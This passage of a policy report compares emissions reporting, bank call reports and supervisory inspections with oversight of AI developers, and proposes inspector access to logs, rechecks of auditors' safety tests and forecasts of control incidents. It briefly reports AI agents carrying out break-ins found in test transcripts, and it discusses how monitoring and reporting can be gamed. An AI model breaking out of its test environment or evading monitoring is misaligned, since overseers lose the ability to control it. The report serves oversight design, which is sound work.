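| Errors it catches well | Typing mistakes, wrong units, sudden jumps | Missing fuel, faulty meters, departures from the approved plan |
| Errors it may miss | A plausible but false figure | A bad factor in the approved plan, or a problem the verifier would rather not report |

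Checking emissions reports with software is cheap, treats every company alike, and avoids the conflict of interest that verifiers can have when companies are their clients. But if a company understated its emissions by 10 percent every year, its reports would contain few irregularities for software to detect. A verifier with access to the company's fuel invoices would be much more likely to catch the error.

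European verifiers have the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat, although they have more to lose, because the bodies that accredit them watch some of their work and can suspend them. There seems to be no comparable experiment testing their honesty. Neither system would have corrected the American methane figures, because a verifier would have confirmed that companies applied the official formula as written.

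The EU expects much more precision from power stations than from AI developers. Verifiers of plants that emit over 500,000 tonnes a year must look for errors that add up to 2 percent or more, while the European Commission accepts a 30 percent error in a developer's estimate of training compute. Much of the difference is due to the money at stake. For a plant that emits 1 million tonnes, a 2 percent error is worth €1.4 million at a carbon price of €70 a tonne.

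### The proposed end of the American program

In September 2025, the EPA proposed permanently ending reporting for 46 categories of emitters and suppliers. Most oil and gas companies would stop reporting and resume with their 2034 emissions, while local gas distributors would stop permanently.

EPA's first argument is cost. It estimates that the program costs companies $303 million a year, of which oil and gas account for $256 million. The total averages about $37,000 for each of the 8,200 that file. Yet the permanent cuts would save only about $50 million a year from 2034, when oil and gas reporting is due to resume.

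EPA's second argument is that the Clean Air Act allows it to collect information only for the purposes of that Act, and that since 2011 it "has not used most of the information" for those purposes. It acknowledges some exceptions, including standards for oil and gas facilities, landfills and power plants. States also use the data for their own inventories, and the Treasury's rules for a carbon storage tax credit refer to it. EPA regards these uses as side benefits that cannot legally justify the program. *Planned Treasury rule change could hide billions in CO2 tax credit claims*, from the energy research institute IEEFA, warns that the change would make companies' claims for the credit harder to verify.

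EPA also considered making the program voluntary but rejected this, partly because companies might submit incomplete or piecemeal reports that the agency would have limited means to verify. The same objection applies to the voluntary arrangements through which the federal government now learns about AI.

The EPA has since reduced its own need for the data. In February 2026, it withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with the vehicle standards that depended on that finding, as its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) explains.

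As of early December 2026, EPA has not finalized its proposal, but it has twice postponed the reports on 2025. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline from March 31 to October 30, 2026. According to Chemnick, the agency expected to have ended the requirement by then. It had not, and on October 8 it moved the deadline to March 10, 2027 (EPA, *GHGRP 2025 reporting deadline extended to March 10, 2027*, 2026). The agency said the delay would let companies benefit from any changes it makes for the 2025 reports.

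In 2022 Congress created a fee on excess methane from oil and gas and told EPA to base the methane reports on empirical data. EPA revised its methods in May 2024, and the 2025 reports were to be the first to use the new methods in full. In July 2025 Congress postponed the fee until 2034. If EPA adopts its proposal unchanged, it will stop collecting the reports before officials can learn much from the improved data.

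Some of the companies that report want to keep the program. In *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, Santarsiero (2026) describes how the oil and gas industry sought weaker methane reporting while trying to save the federal system it relies on. Official figures can help a company satisfy investors or foreign customers, and they are more useful to the company when the official method is lenient.

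### Independent measurements for AI

Measurements that the reporting companies did not control revealed the largest errors in greenhouse gas reports. Comparing filings helped in China, but it could not show which of the two totals was right. Officials who find that a developer's compute and test results are inconsistent would have the same difficulty.

Emissions reports can be checked against measurements of the atmosphere, where everyone's emissions eventually mix, but AI regulators have no equivalent. Outside estimates of compute rarely show what a data center used its chips for, and a model's behavior inside a company may leave no trace elsewhere. Regulators would therefore need access to the systems themselves, with the power to run their own tests and search the original logs.

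Inspectors would also have to look for rare events. A developer's average rate of misbehavior under normal test conditions can miss them, just as an emission factor taken from well sites that are working properly can miss large leaks. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 test transcripts found three break-ins. If each had appeared in only one transcript, an inspector who read 10,000 chosen at random would have had about a 20 percent chance of seeing any of them. An initial scan of every transcript, like the one Anthropic later ran, works better, as when aircraft find plumes by flying over every well site in an area.

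The auditors that AI developers have promised to hire will at first be much like those under Gujarat's old system, chosen and paid by the companies they audit. A government could instead charge developers a fee, pay auditors from the pooled fees and assign them itself. Random assignment would help less in AI than in Gujarat, though, because so few organizations are qualified to do the audits.

Rechecks would be easier to adapt to AI. Suppose an auditor misreports 5 of 50 safety tests, and a government team reruns 10 of them, chosen at random from the 50, on the same version of the model. The team has a 69 percent chance of including at least one misreported test. Because AI models can give different answers each time, the team would need to run each test enough times to tell a false result from ordinary variation. If an auditor's next contract depended on how well its results matched the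 team's, it would have a strong reason to report accurately, even if the developer preferred a different answer.

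## Bank call reports

Every insured American bank files a standard financial statement, the call report, four times a year, and government examiners regularly visit to check the records behind it. Researchers can compare what a bank first reported with what it reported after a visit, so there is unusually good evidence on what inspections add to self-reporting.

### What a bank files

Some states made banks report on their condition in the early 1800s, but the reports gave only broad totals and left out anything the directors wanted to hide, according to *Loss Underreporting and the Auditing Role of Bank Exams* (Gunther and Moore, 2002). In 1869 Congress authorized the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, to "call" for a full statement several times a year. Today's call reports have hundreds of items on a bank's assets, loans, losses, deposits, income and capital. Capital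 is what would remain if the bank sold its assets at their reported value and paid its debts, so it absorbs losses before depositors do.

The report for June 30, 2026 was due on July 30, according to a letter from regulators that Compliance Alliance reposted. Banks with several foreign offices had five more days. The FDIC's *Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income* explains that the chief financial officer signs the report and that two or three directors, depending on the type of bank, attest to it. (The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, or FDIC, insures deposits and supervises many banks.) Software checks the figures before the bank sends them, and the regulators' system checks them again on arrival. The FDIC says a bank can explain an odd figure in a comment, but the system may still reject the report. These checks catch a balance sheet that doesn't balance, but they can't detect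 that a borrower is about to go bankrupt.

Small banks with only domestic offices file a shorter form than large or international ones. The Federal Reserve's *Supporting Statement for the Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income* (2025) estimates that the 709 banks that file with the Federal Reserve spend an average of 45 hours on each report, or about 180 hours and $13,000 a year. The 180 hours are roughly half the 333 hours per company that the Commerce Department expected its quarterly AI reports to take if 15 companies filed them.

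Most of the report is public. One exception is what a bank pays for deposit insurance, because outsiders could use it to work out the confidential rating that examiners gave the bank.

The most important judgment in the report is how much the bank expects to lose on its loans. Suppose a bank has lent $1 billion and expects to lose $20 million. It sets aside a $20 million allowance and records that amount as an expense, called a provision. If a realistic estimate is $50 million, the bank has overstated its profit and capital by $30 million before tax. Only someone who knows the borrowers could notice the error, and a weak bank has a reason to choose the lower figure, because regulators must restrict a bank whose reported capital falls too far.

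### Ranking banks between examinations

Examiners rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (likely to fail soon). The rating is called CAMELS, after the six things it covers: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the bank's ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it) and sensitivity to market risk. Most banks have their next full examination 12 to 18 months later.

Regulators use the call reports to decide which banks need attention. They apply simple screens, such as one for unusually fast loan growth, and statistical models that estimate a bank's rating or risk of failure from many financial ratios. Regulators can add a screen as soon as they notice a new danger, but they can't estimate its effect in a model until it has damaged enough banks to leave a pattern in the data.

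Even an imperfect ranking can save a lot of work. If 20 of 1,000 banks are heading for trouble and examiners can visit 100 early, random visits would reach two of the troubled banks on average. If a ranking put 15 of the 20 among the riskiest 100, examiners would reach 15 with the same number of visits.

*Predicting Bank Failures* (Cole and Gunther, 1998) compared call-report data with examination ratings. An earlier version of the study found that a rating began to lose its value after two quarters. By the third quarter, a model using public accounting data tended to predict the bank's survival better. An examiner learns more than the model's figures can show, but those figures are updated every three months. The model also benefits from examiners' work, because earlier examinations corrected some of its figures.

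### What examiners correct

Gunther and Moore measured those corrections using 25,514 year-end reports from 1996 to 1998. They compared the figures that regulators first treated as final with the figures on file in May 2000, then grouped the banks by when examiners next arrived.

| First examination after the year-end report | Banks that lowered their reported capital | Banks that raised their loan-loss provisions |
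|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Second quarter | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| Third quarter | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| Fourth quarter | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| None that year | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Of the banks whose ratings examiners lowered in the first quarter, 18 percent revised their reported capital downward. Upward revisions were rarer and showed no such pattern.

Examiners might have visited the weakest banks first, and weak banks might have corrected their reports anyway. Gunther and Moore therefore adjusted for each bank's finances and previous rating. They also used the time left before a bank's next examination was due, which affects when examiners arrive but shouldn't otherwise affect whether the bank revises an old report. They still found that an examination in the first half of the year raised the chance of an upward revision to provisions by 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points. That is a large effect,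 since only 1.3 percent of all reports had such a revision.

On average, banks that raised their provisions after an examination in the first half of the year lost capital worth more than 0.5 percent of their assets. For a bank with $1 billion in assets, that is over $5 million, or roughly a twentieth of its capital.

Gunther and Moore found much the same effect at banks with good ratings. This is worrying because regulators visit those banks less often and rely more on their reports. Actual misreporting was probably higher, since a bank could put an examiner's correction in its next report instead of revising the old one. The late 1990s were a calm period for banks. In a downturn, more banks would have losses to hide, while examiners would be busy with the banks already in trouble.

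### Understating risk when capital is short

Large banks also report their own estimates of risk, and regulators use some of these to set how much capital a bank must hold. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested trading-risk estimates from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks. The estimates came from filings to investors rather than call reports, but they are useful because later events show whether they were too low.

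A bank might have estimated that it would lose more than $100 million on only one trading day in 100. The international rules of the time required it to scale this figure up to a ten-day period, about $316 million, and hold at least three times that amount in capital, about $950 million. A bank that understated its risk by a fifth could hold $190 million less. The estimate was checked by counting the days when losses exceeded it. Five or more such days in a year could raise the multiplier from three, and ten or more raised it to four.

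With 63 trading days in a quarter, an honest and accurate bank should exceed its estimate 0.63 times per quarter. The average across 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013 was close to that, at 0.54, but it combined an average of 0.09 before the financial crisis with 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. The estimates were therefore least reliable during the crisis, when regulators most needed them.

Market turmoil alone doesn't explain the pattern of failures, though a sudden crisis could make even honestly built models fail. When a bank started a quarter with capital one standard deviation lower, its losses exceeded its estimate 1.17 more times during that quarter, after adjustment for the bank's typical level and for conditions affecting every bank at the time.

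Begley and colleagues also compared banks on either side of the five-day limit. Those just above it already faced much of the extra scrutiny and had less to lose from another bad quarter. In the following quarter, their losses exceeded their estimates almost five times as often as those of banks just below the limit. Some of the banks above the limit may have had worse models, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence of deliberate understatement.

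The penalty was weak partly because it came later. A bank that is short of capital today may accept a higher requirement next year, when raising money could be easier. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, a desperate company heavily discounts the expected penalty. A developer that needs a successful release to raise its next funding round would be in a similar position.

Regulators can also look for bias by comparing several banks' reports on the same thing. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compares banks' estimates of default risk on loans they had made jointly. Because the banks on each loan were assessing the same borrower, differences between their estimates could not come from differences between borrowers. Banks with less capital reported lower risks, especially on loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to judge.

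The 2014 version of the study, *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, covers 15 banks and 14,870 loans. The estimated chance of default differed by up to one percentage point between banks with low and high capital. On a typical loan, this was enough to change the amount that counts towards capital requirements by a third.

The same bank tended to report lower risks when its own capital was lower, which suggests that banks with little capital weren't just more optimistic. Their risk estimates also did less to explain the interest rates they charged, so they may have known more about their borrowers than they reported. Comparing banks' estimates didn't require knowing the true chance of default, but it would have missed a bias that every bank shared.

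A bank can also make its report look better by changing its business for a few days. This is called window dressing, and it works because much of the call report describes a single date. A bank could reduce its risky lending on June 28, accurately report a safer balance sheet for June 30, and lend again on July 2.

The economist Benjamin Munyan found that non-American banks withdrew an average of about $170 billion from one US short-term funding market at the end of each quarter. Many of them calculated a key capital ratio from their quarter-end figures, while American banks used averages. Banks report quarterly averages for their main kinds of assets and debts in the call report, which makes temporary quarter-end withdrawals much less useful. Averages don't help against a company that prepares for a known test. Research cited in a study of Italian bank inspections by Passalacqua, Angelini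 and colleagues found that banks moved into safer investments before announced stress tests and moved back afterwards.

### Surprise inspections

*The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2020) uses the Bank of Italy's unannounced inspections of small cooperative banks to measure what inspectors find when a bank has no time to prepare.

Each year the Bank of Italy screened out the banks that passed its preliminary tests, leaving about 143 eligible for inspection. A confidential computer ranking and the number of available inspectors determined which of these were inspected, on average 77 of them, with 66 left out. Passalacqua and colleagues found no important differences between the two groups before the inspections, so they treated the choice as close to random. Some doubt remains because they did not have the ranking formula.

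A team of about five inspectors could read loan applications, internal documents and the bank's emails with borrowers. After an inspection, banks increased the loans they classed as non-performing by about 3.6 percent and their provisions for losses by 3.8 percent, compared with eligible banks that weren't inspected. The change came within one quarter. The banks' reports had been too optimistic, and the evidence was in files they didn't have to submit.

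The false reports had also hidden wasteful lending. A bank can lend a failing company enough to pay the interest on its old loan, so that the old loan looks healthy. Inspected banks cut this lending and later lent more to productive companies. Supervisors visited about seven banks a year outside the ranking because they had other information, such as tips from whistleblowers.

In *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk*, Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis studied large euro-area banks from 2020 to 2024. After inspectors visited, banks set aside more money against bad property loans for at least eight quarters. Desk-based reviews had a quicker effect, but it disappeared after two quarters. Supervisors had chosen the banks according to risk, so the comparison doesn't prove that the visits caused the whole difference.

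Desk reviews are still worth doing, because supervisors can review many banks in the time it takes to inspect a few. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025) found that banks in Brazil revealed inconsistencies in their risk reports after supervisors intervened using the central bank's monitoring software. Contact from a supervisor who has noticed a problem may be enough to get a bank to correct its report.

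### Silicon Valley Bank

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that American supervisors anticipated most bank failures accurately, and that stricter supervision made troubled banks recognize more losses and led to faster closures. In the case of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on March 10, 2023, supervisors had much of the information but acted too slowly.

The bank served technology startups. Its parent company's assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, to $211 billion, and the bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. For example, a ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year is worth about 80 percent of its face value when new bonds pay 4 percent.

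Accounting rules let a bank record bonds at their original cost if it intends to keep them until they mature. Most of Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses therefore did not reduce its reported capital. But the call report also lists the market value of these bonds. The report for September 30, 2022, due by early November, showed an unrecorded loss of almost $16 billion, about as much as the bank's entire capital.

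The bank also reported its uninsured deposits, which were about 94 percent of its total deposits at the end of 2022. Customers with uninsured deposits can lose money if a bank fails, so they have a strong reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

Many other banks had similar losses on their bonds. *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (2024) used call reports and filings to investors to show that few US banks had protected themselves against rising rates, and that banks had reclassified about $1 trillion in securities in ways that softened the effect on reported capital. A regulator who looked only at the losses would have suspected many banks, but far fewer had Silicon Valley Bank's combination of large losses and uninsured deposits.

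Its examiners knew things that the call report could not show.

| Date | What supervisors found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Weak preparation for a sudden loss of deposits | Gave the bank six problems to fix |
| May to August 2022 | Poor board oversight and risk management | Added three more, lowered the management rating and began work on an enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | An unreliable model of interest-rate risk | Told the bank to fix it and planned another lower rating |
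| March 2023 | A run on the bank | Closed it, with the agreement and the lower rating unfinished |

The Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, counted 31 unresolved supervisory findings at Silicon Valley Bank when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. It mainly blamed the bank's managers, who had changed the assumptions in their risk model so that the measured risk fell. But it concluded that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they found. Starting in 2020, examiners noted weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate risk, but supervisors issued no formal finding about them until November 2022.

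The review attributed part of the delay to looser rules for banks of this size and to a change in supervisory culture, in which staff felt pressure to gather more evidence and reach consensus before acting. The Federal Reserve was reporting on itself, but the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, also concluded that supervisors had been too slow to escalate.

More frequent call reports would have done little good. The published figures had shown the danger for more than four months, and a report is useless if nobody acts on it. Supervision lacked a point at which the bank's failure to fix a problem would automatically lead to a more serious consequence than another letter.

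### Shorter reports and fewer visits

Regulators have recently been reducing the burden on banks. In December 2025, the Comptroller's office (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued a *Request for Information* asking which parts of the call report they could shorten. They must review the report every five years and remove items they consider unnecessary, according to Orrick's *Banking regulators issue RFI on call report information* (2025). They don't seem to have announced a decision yet.

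ICBA (2026), which represents small banks, wants its members to file only basic statements in the first and third quarters. Regulators would then see details such as overdue loans only twice a year. This reduced reporting may be reasonable for a small, stable bank, but Cole and Gunther's findings suggest that the missing details would matter most when a bank's last examination was more than six months old.

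Since the report for December 31, 2025, banks have had to list loans whose terms they eased for struggling borrowers only if they did so in the previous 12 months. Regulators had first proposed keeping such loans on the list until the bank could show that the borrower had recovered, but they changed the rule after banks objected that it differed from ordinary accounting rules. The narrower definition is simpler and easier to check, but a loan can now leave the list while the borrower is still in difficulty.

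Some examinations will also become less frequent. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026) announced that more small banks could wait 18 months between examinations. Sanneh's *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (2026) reports that as many as 188 may qualify. Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, told staff in October 2025 that her division in Washington would shrink by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. Most examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks, so this doesn't mean examinations will fall by that much.

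Bowman argues that examiners have spent too much time on paperwork. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulators to tout deregulatory agenda to lawmakers*, reports her saying that many of the deficiencies they recorded were gaps in procedure or documentation rather than financial risks. The case of Silicon Valley Bank partly supports this, since a list of 31 findings can make the two or three urgent ones harder to see. But the bank's poor risk model and weak board oversight might also have looked like procedural problems until depositors left.

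### What would carry over to AI

Bank examiners can compare call reports because every bank uses the same definitions, such as when a loan counts as 90 days overdue. AI developers have not agreed on what makes an incident severe or how to measure a model's skill at cyberattacks. Regulators could start with a few items that are easy to define, such as the number of agents a company runs internally and how many of its safety alerts a human has reviewed. They would need to revise the list often, since Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital met the official definition and was still misleading.

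The test that Begley and colleagues used on trading risk could work for AI incidents. Each quarter, a developer would file a forecast of its control incidents, and officials would later compare it with the actual number. If a developer forecast two and had nine, bad luck would be a poor explanation, because if the forecast were accurate and incidents were independent, nine or more would happen in only about one quarter in 4,000. But several incidents can share one cause, so officials would first have to check whether a single fault had produced most of them. They would also need access to the company's logs, because a developer could make its forecast look accurate by not counting incidents.

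A developer that had to describe its internal use of AI on a fixed date could easily window-dress its report by pausing its riskiest agents for that day. A government could prevent this by asking for the quarter's average and highest levels of use, and could verify the figures with an unannounced check of the logs.

Ranking would work less well for AI developers, because the banking models were based on hundreds of failures among thousands of fairly similar companies, and there are only a few frontier developers and no comparable record of disasters. But with so few companies, regulators could keep examiners at all of them, as they do at the largest banks, instead of using a model to choose which one to visit. The METR staff inside Anthropic have some of the access such examiners would need, but no power to order changes.

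Officials with that power would still need a reason to use it before they were certain. For example, a rule could give a developer 60 days to fix a serious weakness in its monitoring, then automatically restrict internal use of the affected models until an examiner confirmed the repair. The restriction would stay in place during any appeal by the developer. This would sometimes penalize a company whose models were safe, but an examiner who found a problem would not have to persuade a long chain of superiors to act while the problem grew.
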